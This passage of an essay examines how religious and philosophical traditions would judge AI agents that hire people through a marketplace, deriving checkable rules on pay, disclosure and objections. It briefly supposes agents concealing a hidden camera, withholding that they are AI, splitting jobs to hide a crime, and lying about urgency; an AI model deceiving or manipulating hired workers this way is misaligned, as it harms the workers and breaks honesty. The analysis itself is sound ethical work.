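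John Paul II's distinction between direct and indirect employers is more useful here. The direct employer is the person or institution that makes the contract with the worker. Indirect employers are the others who largely determine its terms, starting with the state. He says that they bear a real, though less direct, responsibility, and that it does not excuse the direct employer. If the worker's contract is with the shop owner, the owner is the direct employer. The marketplace that decides what a posting must disclose and the company that trained the model to bargain are indirect employers. The agent is neither a person nor an institution, so it would not count as either kind of employer.

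John Paul II's account of indirect employers identifies who has duties more fully than most rules do, but it doesn't divide the duties among them. He admits that the network of indirect employers is "enormously extensive and complicated". Much of his advice is for states and international bodies, such as planning for employment and paying unemployment benefits, and an agent hiring one person can't affect either.

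Leo XIV (2026) returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*. In a chapter on truth, work and freedom, he treats work as more than an instrument, objects to making workers fit machines, and wants people to be able to contest decisions. Catholic Stand's commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, criticizes him for retreating into the familiar language of the two earlier documents when he discusses work. That seems fair of his view that work is more than an instrument, which is close to what John Paul II said about instruments of production. RentAHuman has already provided some minor examples of workers being made to fit machines, in postings that gave them unusable addresses for their results.

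The demand for contestable decisions is the most promising of the three for an agent. It could be specified as "An agent that rejects a worker's result must give the reason in writing and name a person who can reverse the decision." Anyone could check the messages for the reason and the name. Such a rule would have helped the researcher whose work for a RentAHuman bounty got no reply, but only if the named person had read the complaint.

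### Paying by morning

Jewish law is much more specific about when to pay. Deuteronomy 24:14–15 requires hirers to pay a poor laborer before sunset the same day, and Leviticus 19:13 forbids keeping a laborer's wages until morning. The Mishnah, a law code that rabbis compiled around the year 200, extends these verses to other kinds of hire. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Bava Metzia 9:11*, day workers may collect their pay throughout the following night, and night workers throughout the following day. People hired on weekly or yearly terms have similar deadlines, which depend on when the term ends.

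The urgency comes from what workers risk for their pay and has little to do with work being noble. Deuteronomy says that the laborer "sets his soul" on the wage. One teaching in the Talmud, the record of later rabbis' debates about the Mishnah, explains that a laborer climbs a tall ramp or hangs from a tree at the risk of death for the pay. Hadran's *Bava Metzia 112*, an online edition of that page of the Talmud, includes the passage and the rabbis' limits on the rule. A hirer breaks the rule only if the worker has asked for the money and the hirer has it to give. Rav Sheshet, a rabbi, ruled that it covers people paid by the job as well as by the hour, so it would cover the shelves.

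This rule passes the test easily because a payment record shows whether the hirer paid the agreed wage by a known hour. If records are missing, the Talmud lets a worker who claims the wage on time swear an oath and collect, even if the employer says he has already paid, because an employer with many laborers may have forgotten. Software has not eliminated such lapses. Luna, the AI shop manager, lost track of its own attendance policy for months.

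RentAHuman's escrow raises a question the rabbis also discussed: whether a worker can claim from the hirer if a third party fails to pay. If a hirer arranged for a storekeeper or money changer to pay the worker, the prohibition on late payment no longer applied to the hirer. If the storekeeper didn't pay, Rabba said the worker could go back to the hirer, and Rav Sheshet said the worker could not. According to the notes in *Sechirut Chapter 11*, an annotated translation of Maimonides' twelfth-century code, later law requires the worker's agreement to such an arrangement and lets the worker change their mind and claim from the employer. That is a sensible protection, but workers can't use it if they don't know who the employer is.

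### Hiring through a go-between

The Talmud also considers a case very close to hiring by an AI agent. A householder tells someone, "Go and hire workers for me", and the wages come late. According to the teaching in Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 111a*, which begins on the previous page, neither of them has broken the biblical prohibition on late payment, because the householder did not hire the workers and the work was not for the go-between. OU Torah's *Bava Metzia* instead exempts the go-between because he does not owe the wages. On both readings, the prohibition applies only to someone who hired the workers and also either had the work done for him or owed the wages.

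The exemption depends on what the go-between told the workers. If he said "your wages are on the householder", neither man breaks the prohibition on late payment. If he said "your wages are on me", he owes them the money and breaks the prohibition by paying late. Some rabbis used the exemption deliberately. Yehuda bar Mareimar told his attendant to hire workers with the first formula, and Mareimar and Mar Zutra hired workers for each other.

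The householder still owes the wages. The notes to Maimonides add that an employer who escapes the biblical prohibition can still break a rabbinic one. Sefaria's *Rambam, Mishneh Torah, Laws of Hiring 11:5* bases the rabbinic rule on a verse in Proverbs against telling a neighbor to come back tomorrow for something you could give today. ("Rambam" is another name for Maimonides.) According to *Daily Rambam Summaries 1 Chapter cycle*, Maimonides also ruled that a go-between who doesn't make clear that the employer owes the wages is liable for the delay himself.

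An AI agent fits the loophole because the shop owner did not hire the worker and the shelves are not for the agent. Maimonides' fix would not work, because the agent spends its principal's money and has none of its own to lose. One could make the marketplace liable instead. A simpler answer is that the agent doesn't count as a go-between. In Jewish law, a legal agent must be competent to bear obligations, so a child generally cannot be one, and software seems to fail the same condition. If the agent is a tool, like a letter or a telephone, the owner hired the worker directly and must pay by morning.

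That argument extends the Talmud, and a rabbinic court might reject it. But a specification can reach the same result with its own rule: "Before a worker accepts, the agent must name the person who owes the wage, and that person must pay by the following morning." This rule keeps the Talmud's insight that workers should know whom to ask for their money, and it removes the advantage of hiring through someone else.

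In another passage, from Hadran's *Bava Metzia 76*, an employer tells a go-between to offer workers four dinars, but he offers three and they accept. They have no claim to the fourth dinar because they agreed to three, but they do have a legitimate grievance against the go-between, who withheld "good from him to whom it is due". If the shop owner had authorized $120 and the agent had offered $50 on its own initiative, the worker could not sue, on this view, but could fairly resent what the agent did. The owner in the shelving case only said "cheaply", which makes the grievance harder to establish.

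Human go-betweens had to live among people who resented them, so a moral grievance had consequences for them. An AI agent can complete a thousand hires regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The grievance will have no effect on software unless it becomes a constraint, such as "offer no less than the principal has authorized for the job".

### Stopping midway and local custom

In Bava Metzia 10a, Rav, a third-century rabbi, rules that a laborer may quit even in the middle of the day. The Talmud bases this on Leviticus 25:55, where God calls the Israelites his servants, so they are not "servants to servants". The laborer's service to God therefore limits the hirer's authority.

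Quitting can cost the worker money. Rabbi Dosa's formula, in the same passage as the misstated wage, subtracts the cost of finishing the job from the agreed price. If the shelving worker agreed to $120 and left halfway, and a replacement wanted $90 for the rest, the first worker would get $30. Later Jewish law keeps this formula for people who work by the job but gives a day laborer the value of the work already done, which here might be $60. An agent can follow either version, because both specify what to pay and when.

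The rule has an unpleasant exception for urgent work. If the employer would suffer a serious loss, such as flax rotting in its soaking vat, and can find nobody else, he may hire replacements at the first workers' expense. Or he may deceive the workers by promising them double and then paying only the original wage. Missing a Friday deadline for shelves is hardly a comparable loss, but copying the whole rule into an agent's specification would still permit the agent to lie to workers whenever it judged a job urgent enough.

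Where the parties left terms open, the Mishnah relies on local custom. An employer cannot make laborers start early and stay late where that isn't customary, and he must feed them where employers customarily do. According to the discussion of Bava Metzia 83a on Sefaria, higher pay doesn't change the rule on hours, because the laborers can answer that the extra money was for better work, not longer hours.

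The Mishnah illustrates the point with another go-between. Rabbi Yohanan ben Matya sent his son to hire laborers, and the son promised them food without saying what kind. The father worried that even a banquet fit for King Solomon might not fulfill that promise, so he told his son to specify bread and beans before the laborers started work. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel replied that this was unnecessary because local custom determines what food is owed. A shop owner whose agent promises a worker "lunch and everything you need" is in the father's position.

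Local custom is a good default for software because it binds the hirer on any point the agreement doesn't cover, and an agent can identify it by surveying local jobs. Under a Talmudic rule, an employer who promises to pay what the town pays owes the average of the lowest and highest wages. If shelving jobs in the town pay between $80 and $160, the employer owes $120. But the quality of a custom depends on who sets it, and agents may soon help set it. If they fill a town with $50 jobs, $50 becomes the custom, and an agent that checks the going rate will find its own earlier offers. A custom of filming workers without telling them could develop in the same way.

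### Before the sweat dries

Islamic sources also praise manual work. Al-Bukhari's collection, which Sunni Muslims regard as the most reliable, includes a hadith (a report of what Muhammad said or did) saying that nobody eats better food than what they earn with their own hands. In Ibn Majah's collection, Muhammad tells hirers to pay a worker "before his sweat dries". Some scholars consider this saying's chain of transmission weak, but others accept the saying because similar reports support it. In a better attested hadith in al-Bukhari, God declares himself the opponent of anyone who hires a worker, receives the full work and withholds the wage.

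Read literally, the sweat rule is stricter than the Jewish deadline. Jurists generally take it to mean paying without delay once payment is due, and they let the parties agree on a date. An agent could obey even the literal version by approving the photographs and releasing the money within seconds. By the literal standard, RentAHuman's two-day wait when an agent doesn't respond is needlessly slow. The Talmud excuses the market traders of Sura from the biblical prohibition if they wait until market day to pay, because everybody knew that they had no money before then, but a well-funded agent doesn't have that excuse.

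Islamic law also requires both sides to know the wage in advance. Abu Sa'id al-Khudri, a companion of Muhammad, taught that anyone who hires a worker should tell him his wage, and jurists made this a condition of a valid contract of hire. They object to *gharar*, uncertainty that leaves one side gambling on the terms. If nobody named the wage, the contract is defective, but a worker who has done the job can usually claim the customary wage for similar work.

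The rule that a hirer must state the wage before work begins passes the test unchanged. The messages show whether the hirer did so. The rule would exclude a posting that promises "good pay for the right person". But it only requires that the worker know the wage, so an agent that clearly offers $50 has complied with it.

### Right livelihood and Schumacher

The Buddhist tradition starts from work's effect on the worker. Right livelihood, part of the Buddha's Eightfold Path for ending suffering, means earning a living without causing harm. In the Vanijja Sutta, a short discourse, the Buddha names five trades that lay followers should avoid: weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants and poisons. Monks who have translated the list disagree on whether "living beings" means only people or also animals. The rule is mainly about which trade to practice and gives little guidance on how to treat the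 people one hires.

Right livelihood addresses the content of the job, which rules on wages miss. An agent could pay promptly, at a known rate above any wage floor, for one of the dishonest jobs on RentAHuman and still draw the worker into a harmful way of earning a living. "Do not hire anyone to deceive a third party" would be a reasonable extension of right livelihood, and an auditor could check most postings against it. The original list of prohibited trades applies less well outside Buddhism, since an agent that followed it would refuse to hire for a kosher butcher or a monastery that makes wine.

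The Sigalovada Sutta, another early discourse, does set duties for employers. The Buddha tells a householder to assign servants work that suits their strength, supply food and wages, care for them when they are ill, share treats with them and let them off work at the proper times. These duties suit a household with permanent servants. The duties to match work to strength and to supply food and wages apply best to one evening's work, but the Buddha names no amount for the wages.

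E. F. Schumacher, an economist who had advised the government of Burma, took the idea of right livelihood much further in his essay *Buddhist Economics* (1966). He gives work three functions: to let people use and develop their faculties, to help them overcome self-centeredness by joining others in a common task, and to produce the goods that a decent life requires. He considered it close to criminal to organize work so that it becomes meaningless or nerve-racking, because doing so shows more concern for goods than for people. Russell wanted machines to give workers more leisure, but Schumacher thought that treating leisure as an alternative to work misunderstood both.

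Schumacher illustrates this with a borrowed comparison of two looms. The carpet loom is a tool that helps the weaver's hands, whereas the power loom does the essentially human part of the work itself. Leo XIV objects in much the same spirit to making workers fit machines. An AI agent complicates the comparison because it doesn't operate the drill, but it may take over the planning and leave a person to carry out its instructions.

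The rule "Give workers a chance to develop" fails the test because a worker who has hung shelves for thirty years may not develop by hanging one more, and no observer could say whether the agent was at fault. A narrower rule, "Specify the result, and leave the method to the worker unless safety requires otherwise," does better because an auditor could read the instructions and see whether the agent dictated the method. Some workers would prefer step-by-step instructions, so the rule should let them ask for them.

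Schumacher is a weak source on what Buddhists believe. He became a Catholic in 1971, and in *Small Is Beautiful*, the book that made the essay famous, he wrote that he chose Buddhism incidentally and that Christianity, Islam or Judaism would have served as well. His argument should be judged on what he says about work.

### Other people's theology, and human masters

Some of these rules depend on religious beliefs, and a secular or Hindu shopkeeper who doesn't share those beliefs may object. Leo XIII says that workers cannot consent to treatment that defeats the purpose of their existence, because the rights at stake belong to God. Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept that argument. The Buddha's list of trades also loses much of its support without the beliefs behind it.

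Prompt payment is much easier to justify without theology, because laborers may risk their lives for their pay, as in the rabbis' example of a man on a ramp, and people with little money cannot wait long for it. The case for stating the wage in advance doesn't need theology either. The right to stop midway is an intermediate case. The original argument for it is that workers belong to God, but someone who thinks that people belong to nobody can reach the same rule.

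Agreement among the Catholic, Jewish and Islamic traditions on prompt payment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three are not independent. When Leo XIII condemns employers who hold back wages, he quotes a New Testament verse that echoes the Hebrew Bible, and Islam developed in contact with both Jews and Christians. The Buddhist discourses are more independent, but they mention wages without setting a deadline for paying them.

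Removing the theology also means deciding again whom a rule protects. The Mishnah gives a resident foreigner who keeps certain basic laws only part of the protection against late payment, and the notes to Maimonides trace this to a reading of "your colleague" in Leviticus as a fellow Jew. A worldwide marketplace would have to drop that distinction. Most people would welcome this, but they should acknowledge that it changes the original rule.

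The other objection is that these rules were written for human masters, who could go hungry, feel shame and fear God, which is why they come with threats. Leo XIII warns that withheld wages cry out to heaven, and one rabbi thought that an employer who withheld them would lose his own soul. An agent has nothing to fear from either threat. But the rules exist to protect the worker, who needs the money by morning whether a person or an agent did the hiring. The agent's owner can still feel shame, and the harness can hold the agent to the payment deadline without relying on shame.

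The objection does show that the rules can't be copied unchanged. Some allow for human limits. The rabbis, for example, give an employer all night to find the coins and excuse one who has forgotten, but an agent with a funded account needs less time. Other rules rely on judgment that a human master could be expected to have. The rule "Assign work that suits their strength" is easy to follow for someone who can see that a worker is tired, but much harder for an agent that has read only a profile.

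### Four verdicts on the shelves

Each tradition can be asked about an open offer of $50, a hidden camera, and a worker who wants to leave halfway.

| | $50, stated openly | Hidden camera | Leaving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Unjust if the worker accepts out of need | No specific rule in the older encyclicals | Workers must finish what they freely and fairly agreed to do |
| Jewish | Possibly an unfair price | Falls under a general ban on deception | Allowed, with an adjustment to the pay |
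| Islamic | Generally valid | Conflicts with a Quranic ban on spying | Generally not allowed without a good excuse |
| Buddhist | No fixed amount | Conflicts with right livelihood if it involves trickery | No specific rule |

Jewish law is stricter about price than the case of the three dinars suggests. Its rule against overcharging and underpaying in sales can undo a deal if the price is more than one-sixth away from the market value. Maimonides exempted day laborers from this rule but applied it to people who, like the shelving worker, take on a whole job for a fixed price. At a market rate of $120, the worker could challenge an offer below $100, unless they knew that rate and expressly gave up the claim. Leo XIII's floor might be $80 or $160, depending on how many unpaid hours it has to cover. Islamic jurists would be more likely to ask whether the worker understood the offer, and many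 would let someone out of a badly one-sided bargain only if there had been deception.

The traditions all hold that workers should get their wages, but they disagree about $50. An agent would satisfy nearly all of these rules if it offered $120, named the owner as the person responsible for paying, left the camera off and paid when the last shelf went up. The exception is Leo XIII's floor at its higher estimate, which would require the owner to pay $160 and still leave a gain of $40.

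The traditions disagree more sharply about whether a worker may quit partway through a job. Leo XIII says workers must complete work that was freely and fairly agreed, and most Islamic jurists treat hire as a contract that binds both sides. Jewish law allows the worker to quit before the job is done. An agent cannot follow all three, so whoever writes its specification will have to decide whether it may hold a worker to the job.

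## Rules for hirers in Kantian, Marxian, recognition and republican thought

A shopkeeper who rejects the theology behind the religious rules can still find secular philosophical reasons to treat a hired worker well. Kantians object to using people, Marxists to what wage labor does to workers, recognition theorists to ignoring workers' contributions, and republicans to holding unchecked power over them. These theories support several clear rules about what a hirer must disclose, but none of them determines what price an agent should offer.

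### Kant on price and dignity

In his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant divides what people value into what has a price and what has dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it. The shop owner, for example, could spend $120 on shelves or on a new till and be equally content. What has dignity has no equivalent, so it can't be replaced in this way.

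Kant gives dignity to morality, and to human beings because they are capable of it. He places work among the things that have a price instead: "Skill and industry in labor have a market price." So he firmly defends the worker's dignity but, in this passage at least, denies that work itself has any.

Kant concludes that people must treat humanity "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" matters, because all hiring uses people as means. The owner uses the worker to get shelves and the worker uses the owner to get money, but neither wrongs the other by doing so. Kant's example of a wrong is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender cannot possibly agree to this, because he has agreed to a loan and the borrower plans to keep the money.

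### O'Neill's test of possible consent

Onora O'Neill, in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), builds a general test on this idea. She first rejects three common views of what it means to treat others as persons. A warm manner isn't enough, since a charming seducer has one, and it isn't necessary, since customers can treat a salesperson decently but impersonally. Actual consent isn't enough either, because people may not know important parts of the plan they are agreeing to. Asking what a fully rational person would agree to is dangerous, because it can excuse coercing people on behalf of a more rational self. An agent could easily make this last mistake by deciding that a rational worker wouldn't mind the camera.

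O'Neill asks instead whether the other person *could* consent to the principle someone is acting on, which Kantians call a maxim. For hired work, the argument goes like this:

1. Persons have dignity, so nobody may use them merely as means.
2. Someone who acts on a principle to which another person could not possibly consent uses that person merely as a means.
3. Nobody can consent to a principle of deceiving or coercing them, because deception hides what they would be agreeing to and coercion removes the option of refusing.
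4. So hirers must not deceive or coerce workers.

Samuel Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, gives an example that supports premise 3. Suppose you plan to get $20 from him with a lying promise, but he sees through it. He can still decide to give you the money, but he can't agree to the deceit, because if he agreed to it, it would no longer be deceit.

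An agent can deceive a worker without stating anything false, by describing the shelves in detail and leaving out the camera. So the rule has to cover omissions: "An agent must not withhold a fact about a job because the worker would refuse, or ask for more, if they knew it." In the shelving case, the agent's estimate that the worker would want another $10 shows that the fact mattered. If an agent records no such estimate, an auditor could pose as the worker and ask whether there is a camera. A specification could also list facts that the agent must always disclose, such as any monitoring and the fact that it is an AI, neither of which Bengt disclosed to the man who assembled the gym.

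A second rule, on coercion, is that "an agent must not use pay or a review that the worker has already earned to get anything outside the agreement." An agent would break this rule if it withheld $120 for finished shelves until the worker also painted the wall. The messages and payment record would show the violation.

Critics say the test rules out innocent acts. In an example from Samuel Kerstein, someone gives CPR to an unconscious jogger. The jogger cannot consent, but few people would call the rescue wrong. Japa Pallikkathayil adds that Kant himself allowed force in self-defense and in law enforcement. A hirer can also have a good reason to hide something, as when a company pays people to compare two colas without telling them the brands.

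Kahn replies that O'Neill's test applies only to a person's fundamental principles, so the deception in a surprise party can be acceptable. He adds that some force, such as enforcing the law, may be needed to make consent possible at all. This reply helps with the police case, but a hirer could use it to call almost any deception superficial. The cola company could more simply tell the tasters that it will hide the brands until the end, so that they can agree to the concealment without knowing what is concealed. The shop owner could likewise say that a camera may be on at any time, and the worker could ask for higher pay in return.

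The test hardly constrains pay. An open offer of $50 passes because the worker knows the price and can refuse. An offer of $120 with a secret camera fails, although the worker would come out $60 ahead. In a passage Kahn quotes, O'Neill suggests that prostitutes may be coerced when they agree to terms with a client, but that "it may not be the client who coerces". Poverty may similarly leave the shelving worker with no real choice. But if the hirer isn't the one coercing the worker, O'Neill's remark doesn't show what the hirer should do differently.

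A Kantian could also appeal to the duty to help others pursue their ends. In the 1990 reprint of *Between consenting adults*, O'Neill argues that treating people as persons takes more than not using them. The duty to help is a reason to pay more than $50, but Kant doesn't specify how much help it requires, and the owner could fulfill it by giving the extra money to a food bank instead.

### Marx on estranged labor

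In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Karl Marx argues that under capitalism the worker "sinks to the level of a commodity". He describes four forms of estrangement. Workers are estranged from what they make, because it belongs to someone else and confronts them as "a power independent of the producer". They are estranged from the activity of working, which they do because they must and avoid when they can. They are estranged from their human nature, because people can make things freely and deliberately, but wage labor reduces this ability to a way of staying alive. They are also estranged from one another.

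His argument can be put in four steps:

1. Human beings flourish by making things freely and deliberately.
2. People who must sell their labor to live control neither the work nor the product.
3. So wage labor estranges them from the product, the work, their human nature and other people.
4. An economy that depends on wage labor is therefore bad for workers, however well it pays them.

Premise 2 is about how people have to live, which no single hirer caused. The shelving worker has to sell labor for a living whether the agent offers $50 or $120. Marx says that a forced rise in wages would only be better pay for a slave and wouldn't win the worker human dignity. He also doesn't accuse employers of cheating. According to Allen Wood's *Marx and Kant on Capitalist Exploitation* (2017), Marx considered capitalism exploitative but not unjust. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx declined to hold individuals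 responsible for the economic relations that had shaped them. An agent that applied his argument directly would have to stop hiring, which would cost this worker an evening's income and leave the economy unchanged.

A few jobs fit the first form of estrangement unusually well. RentAHuman, for example, offers workers who will record household chores to train robots. Someone paid to film themselves folding laundry may be helping to build a machine that will later do the job for less. Their product would then become, almost literally, a power over its producer. This supports a rule: "Before a worker accepts, the agent must disclose any plan to use the result to train a system to do the same kind of work." An auditor could compare the posting with what the principal later did with the video.

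A Marxist could fairly call this disclosure rule weak, since a person who needs the money will probably make the video anyway, and disclosure doesn't change who owns the robot. But knowing about the robot at least gives the worker a reason to ask for more money or look for a different job.

Rainer Forst's *Noumenal Alienation* (2017) describes a kind of alienation that can occur in a single hiring. For Forst, people are alienated when they deny others equal standing as authorities over moral and political norms, or fail to see themselves as having it. Dignity in this sense "can be denied or violated, but it cannot be lost". On this view, an agent that gives orders all evening and refuses to explain any of them could wrong the worker, whoever owns the shop.

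### Schwartz on fragmented work

Adina Schwartz (1982), in *Meaningful Work*, objects to jobs in which workers repeat the same tasks while other people decide the order, the pace and even the movements. Workers in these jobs end up "blindly pursuing ends that others have chosen". She starts with Adam Smith's pin factory, which divided the making of a pin into 18 operations, many of them done by people who did nothing else. She finds the same pattern in assembly lines, keypunching and automated checkouts.

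Her argument rests on autonomy, by which she means forming aims, choosing ways to achieve them and adjusting both in light of experience. A just society respects all its members as autonomous agents. Routine jobs give people almost no chance to exercise autonomy. She concludes that nobody should have to do such jobs, and that governments should help reorganize industrial work.

AI agents could make fragmented work much cheaper to organize, because software can do the coordinating that once required a foreman. Suppose the agent splits the shelving job into four postings at $12.50 each, keeping the total at $50. One person measures the wall, another cuts boards to a list of lengths, a third drills at marked points, and a fourth puts in the screws. None of them needs to know that they are building shelves, and the person cutting the boards can't warn anybody that the boards are too thin to hold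 tins of paint.

Splitting work into small tasks can also hide a crime. An agent could pay one person to photograph the back door of a jewelry shop, another to note when the staff leave and a third to rent a van. Each task looks harmless, but all three people would probably refuse if they saw the plan. O'Neill's argument already rules this out, because the agent is hiding a fact that would change their answers. Schwartz's argument also covers the board cutter, who might not have asked for more money after learning about the shelves but would have had something to think about.

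Both arguments support the rule that an agent that splits a project into tasks must tell each worker, before they accept, what the project is for and how the task fits into it. Telling the board cutter "shelves for heavy paint tins in a shop" would be enough, and it gives away no trade secrets. An auditor could check this by comparing each posting with the agent's plan. Schwartz's argument also supports the rule derived earlier from Schumacher, that an agent should specify the result and leave the method to the worker.

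But Schwartz is writing about jobs that people do all day, and an hour of drilling holes hardly damages anyone's autonomy. The best-known evidence is also about long-term work. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler interviewed several hundred American men twice, ten years apart, and concluded in 1978 that more complex work made people more intellectually flexible, and that this flexibility also led to more complex work. That tells us little about a carpenter who does one odd job. It is more worrying for a person who makes a living from forty fragments of work a week, each from a different agent. No single agent would have caused the problem or could detect it, but the marketplace could detect it.

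The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that some people would rather have undemanding work and keep their energy for their families or for politics. His objection counts against Schwartz's conclusion that nobody should do routine jobs, but not against explaining the project, since people who hear the explanation can still choose a dull task.

### Honneth on recognition

In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), G. W. F. Hegel argued that people gain honor by belonging to a recognized trade, and that the poor lose more than income when they can't support themselves by their own work. The German philosopher Axel Honneth developed this into a broader theory in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992). He thinks people need love from those close to them, equal respect under the law, and social esteem for what they contribute. They seek much of that esteem through work. In a later essay, *Work and Recognition*,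 he argues that market societies implicitly promise this esteem, so critics can hold them to their own standard when a job pays too little to live on or keeps others from seeing what the worker contributes.

Applied to hiring, the argument runs:

1. People need others' esteem in order to value their own abilities.
2. In market societies, they get much of it by contributing through work.
3. Other people can't esteem a contribution if they don't know who made it, and workers can't take pride in one they don't know they made.
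4. So whoever organizes the work should make each person's contribution visible.

This leads to a rule about the end of a job: "An agent must tell the worker whether it has accepted the result and what the result is for, and must tell its principal who did the work." Otherwise, the shop owner in the shelving case might find the shelves up on Friday and never learn who built them. This worry has some practical basis, since nearly all the completed RentAHuman bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar examined showed no worker as hired. The rule needs an exception for workers who would rather the owner didn't have their name.

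But esteem that a rule requires may have little value. An agent can send a thousand warm messages for almost nothing, and workers will soon learn to ignore them. Honneth himself warned, in *Recognition as Ideology*, that praise can persuade people to accept a subordinate place, as when society celebrates the good housewife or the heroic soldier. He suggests checking whether any material improvement accompanies the praise. Russell was similarly suspicious of rich people who praised labor.

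The rule avoids much of this difficulty because it requires information, not praise. A worker who hears that the shelves now hold the paint display can decide whether to be proud of them. A good review, like the one Bengt left, is more useful than a private compliment because future hirers will read it. The rule works whether or not a machine's own esteem could be worth anything, because it also requires the agent to tell the human owner who did the work.

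Honneth also treats pay partly as a measure of esteem, which suggests that $50 for a $120 job is an insult. Nancy Fraser disagreed in their joint book, *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), arguing that markets also follow an economic logic that has little to do with esteem. Her view fits the shelving case better. The worker would accept $50 because they need money, and an agent seeking the lowest price would make the same offer to a master carpenter who needed it as much. So the low price may be unfair, but it doesn't show a low opinion of the work.

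### Anderson and Pettit on domination

Republicanism here means a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, unconnected with the American party. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. The slave of a kindly master is still unfree, because the master may change his mind. Paying the man at the gym ten times the minimum wage therefore wouldn't have satisfied Pettit that Bengt treated him acceptably. Pettit would also ask what the man could have done if Bengt had refused to pay.

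Elizabeth Anderson applies this idea to employment in *Private Government* (2017). She defines a government as existing wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions. It is private when those who take the orders have no standing to question them. She thinks most American workplaces are private governments. Her examples include Apple shop staff who waited without pay while the company searched their bags, and poultry workers whose employer kept them from using the bathroom.

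For a hirer, the argument is:

1. People are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will.
2. A hirer can give a worker orders and back them by refusing payment, ending the job or leaving a bad review.
3. If nothing limits these powers, the hirer can use them at will.
4. So there must be limits that the worker can rely on.

Anderson names four ways to protect people under any government: the rule of law, constitutional rights, a voice in decisions, and the freedom to leave. For an agent that hires someone, they could become these rules:

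- The agent may reject work only on grounds that it stated before the worker accepted, and it must say which ground applies.
- Its orders may cover only the agreed task and safety on the site.
- A named person with the power to release the payment must hear the worker's objection.
- The worker may leave at any time, with pay for the part already done and no bad review for leaving.

"Level to within three millimeters and able to hold 40 kilograms" would count as a stated ground, since either side could check it with a spirit level and some weights, but "to the owner's satisfaction" would not, because it leaves the hirer free to decide anything. The rule about objections resembles the one drawn earlier from Leo XIV. Anderson wants more than this for workers and favors giving employees a share in running their firms, as German law does for large companies, but a job that one person finishes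 in an evening has no workforce to elect representatives.

An easygoing boss also looks less ideal under these rules. The employee who kept arriving late benefited from Luna's leniency until somebody told Luna to look up its attendance policy, which could have happened at any time. Luna's staff at least had employment law and a human review to protect them, but a stranger hired online may lack these protections.

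Defenders of the market, such as Robert Nozick, would answer that the worker can turn the job down. Anderson compares this to saying that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison works well for an employee who would lose a home or health insurance by quitting, but badly for the shelving worker, who can ignore the agent's message and lose only the chance of one evening's pay.

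But the worker's position gets weaker during the job. When the last shelf is up, the worker has already spent the evening on it, and the agent decides whether to approve the payment. Walking away then means giving up the money. So the rules on stated grounds and objections matter most at the end of the job, when the freedom to leave does little to protect the worker. That freedom is also worth less if most local jobs come from agents running the same model, since the next hirer may be just as likely to reject good work.

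Hearing objections costs money too. At typical RentAHuman prices, an hour of a reviewer's time could easily cost more than the job. Paying the worker by default if nobody has reviewed the objection within two days would keep this expense manageable. RentAHuman already has a similar default for some offers. Some workers would abuse this by objecting to every rejection, but at these prices a hirer might prefer paying for a few bad jobs to reviewing every objection.

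### How hirers treat workers and what the work is like

The rules from all four theories fit on one page of instructions to the agent in the shelving case.

| Rule | Main source | For the shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Don't hide facts that would change the answer | O'Neill | Disclose the camera |
| Don't use earned pay as leverage | O'Neill | Release the money without asking for extra work |
| Disclose plans to train a replacement | Marx | Mention any plan to train a robot on the footage |
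| Explain the whole project | Schwartz | Say that the boards are for heavy tins |
| Report the outcome and name the worker | Honneth | Tell the worker that the shelves passed, and tell the owner who built them |
| Reject only on stated grounds | Anderson and Pettit | Agree on level and load in advance |
| Keep to the agreed task | Anderson and Pettit | Give no orders about what the worker wears or says |
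| Hear objections | Anderson and Pettit | Name a person who can release the money |
| Let the worker leave | Anderson and Pettit | Pay for the shelves already up |

These rules all concern how the hirer treats the worker. They apply to what an agent says, conceals, orders or pays during one job, and most of these actions leave a record.

Marx, Schwartz and Honneth also want the work itself to express the worker's nature, exercise their judgment or earn them esteem. Whether a job does so depends partly on the worker's skills, their other jobs and their reasons for taking it. Hanging a shelf may take all the judgment a beginner has, while a carpenter with thirty years' experience could do it with almost no thought. The agent might send both the same instructions, so the difference wouldn't appear in its messages.

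Some demands about content can still become rules. For example, the rule "If one person can do the whole job on time for the same price, offer it as one job" would stop the agent from splitting the shelving job into four postings at $12.50. The agent has the prices and the deadline, and an auditor could check both. But the rule no longer applies if splitting the job saves even a dollar. To be a useful constraint, it would have to forbid splitting even when hiring one worker costs somewhat more, say up to 10%. Schwartz's argument gives a reason for accepting some extra cost but doesn't show how much.

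If a developer includes only the rules that are easiest to check, most will be about how to treat workers. An agent could follow all of them while dividing a town's odd jobs into ten-minute tasks and explaining the purpose of each. Anderson would see some improvement in the workers' position, but Schwartz would still object to their jobs, and Marx would object to the economy in which they had to take them.

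None of the four theories sets a price for the shelves. O'Neill's test allows an openly stated $50, and Marx would not think that $120 restored the worker's dignity. Honneth's concern about low pay is whether someone can live on what they earn, which one evening's work doesn't determine. Republicans have reason to care that the worker is short of money, because people with savings can refuse bad terms more easily. But that is a better argument for income support, which would help the worker refuse every bad offer, than for making this owner pay an extra $70. An owner who wants a figure would have to get it from a wage law, local custom or one of the religious rules on fair prices.

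## Whether it matters that the one giving orders is a machine

Suppose two workers each put up the same shelves for $120, with the camera off. The shop owner texts instructions to one, and the owner's AI agent texts exactly the same instructions to the other, who knows they come from an AI. If the owner has treated both workers equally well, the rules for human hirers apply to agents unchanged. If the worker under the agent has an additional complaint, agents need extra rules or should leave some jobs for people to assign.

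Those who think workers have an extra complaint when a machine gives the orders mostly argue that a machine cannot recognize anyone as a person, that nobody answers for its decisions, or that nothing checks its power. Researchers have tested how people react to being managed by algorithms, but mostly with systems far simpler than today's agents, such as software that gives warehouse workers lists of goods to collect.

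### Recognition from a machine

The argument from recognition builds on Honneth's view that people need others to respect them and to value what they contribute:

1. Respecting workers includes recognizing them as equals who have contributed something.
2. Only someone who can understand a person's standing, and care about it, can recognize them.
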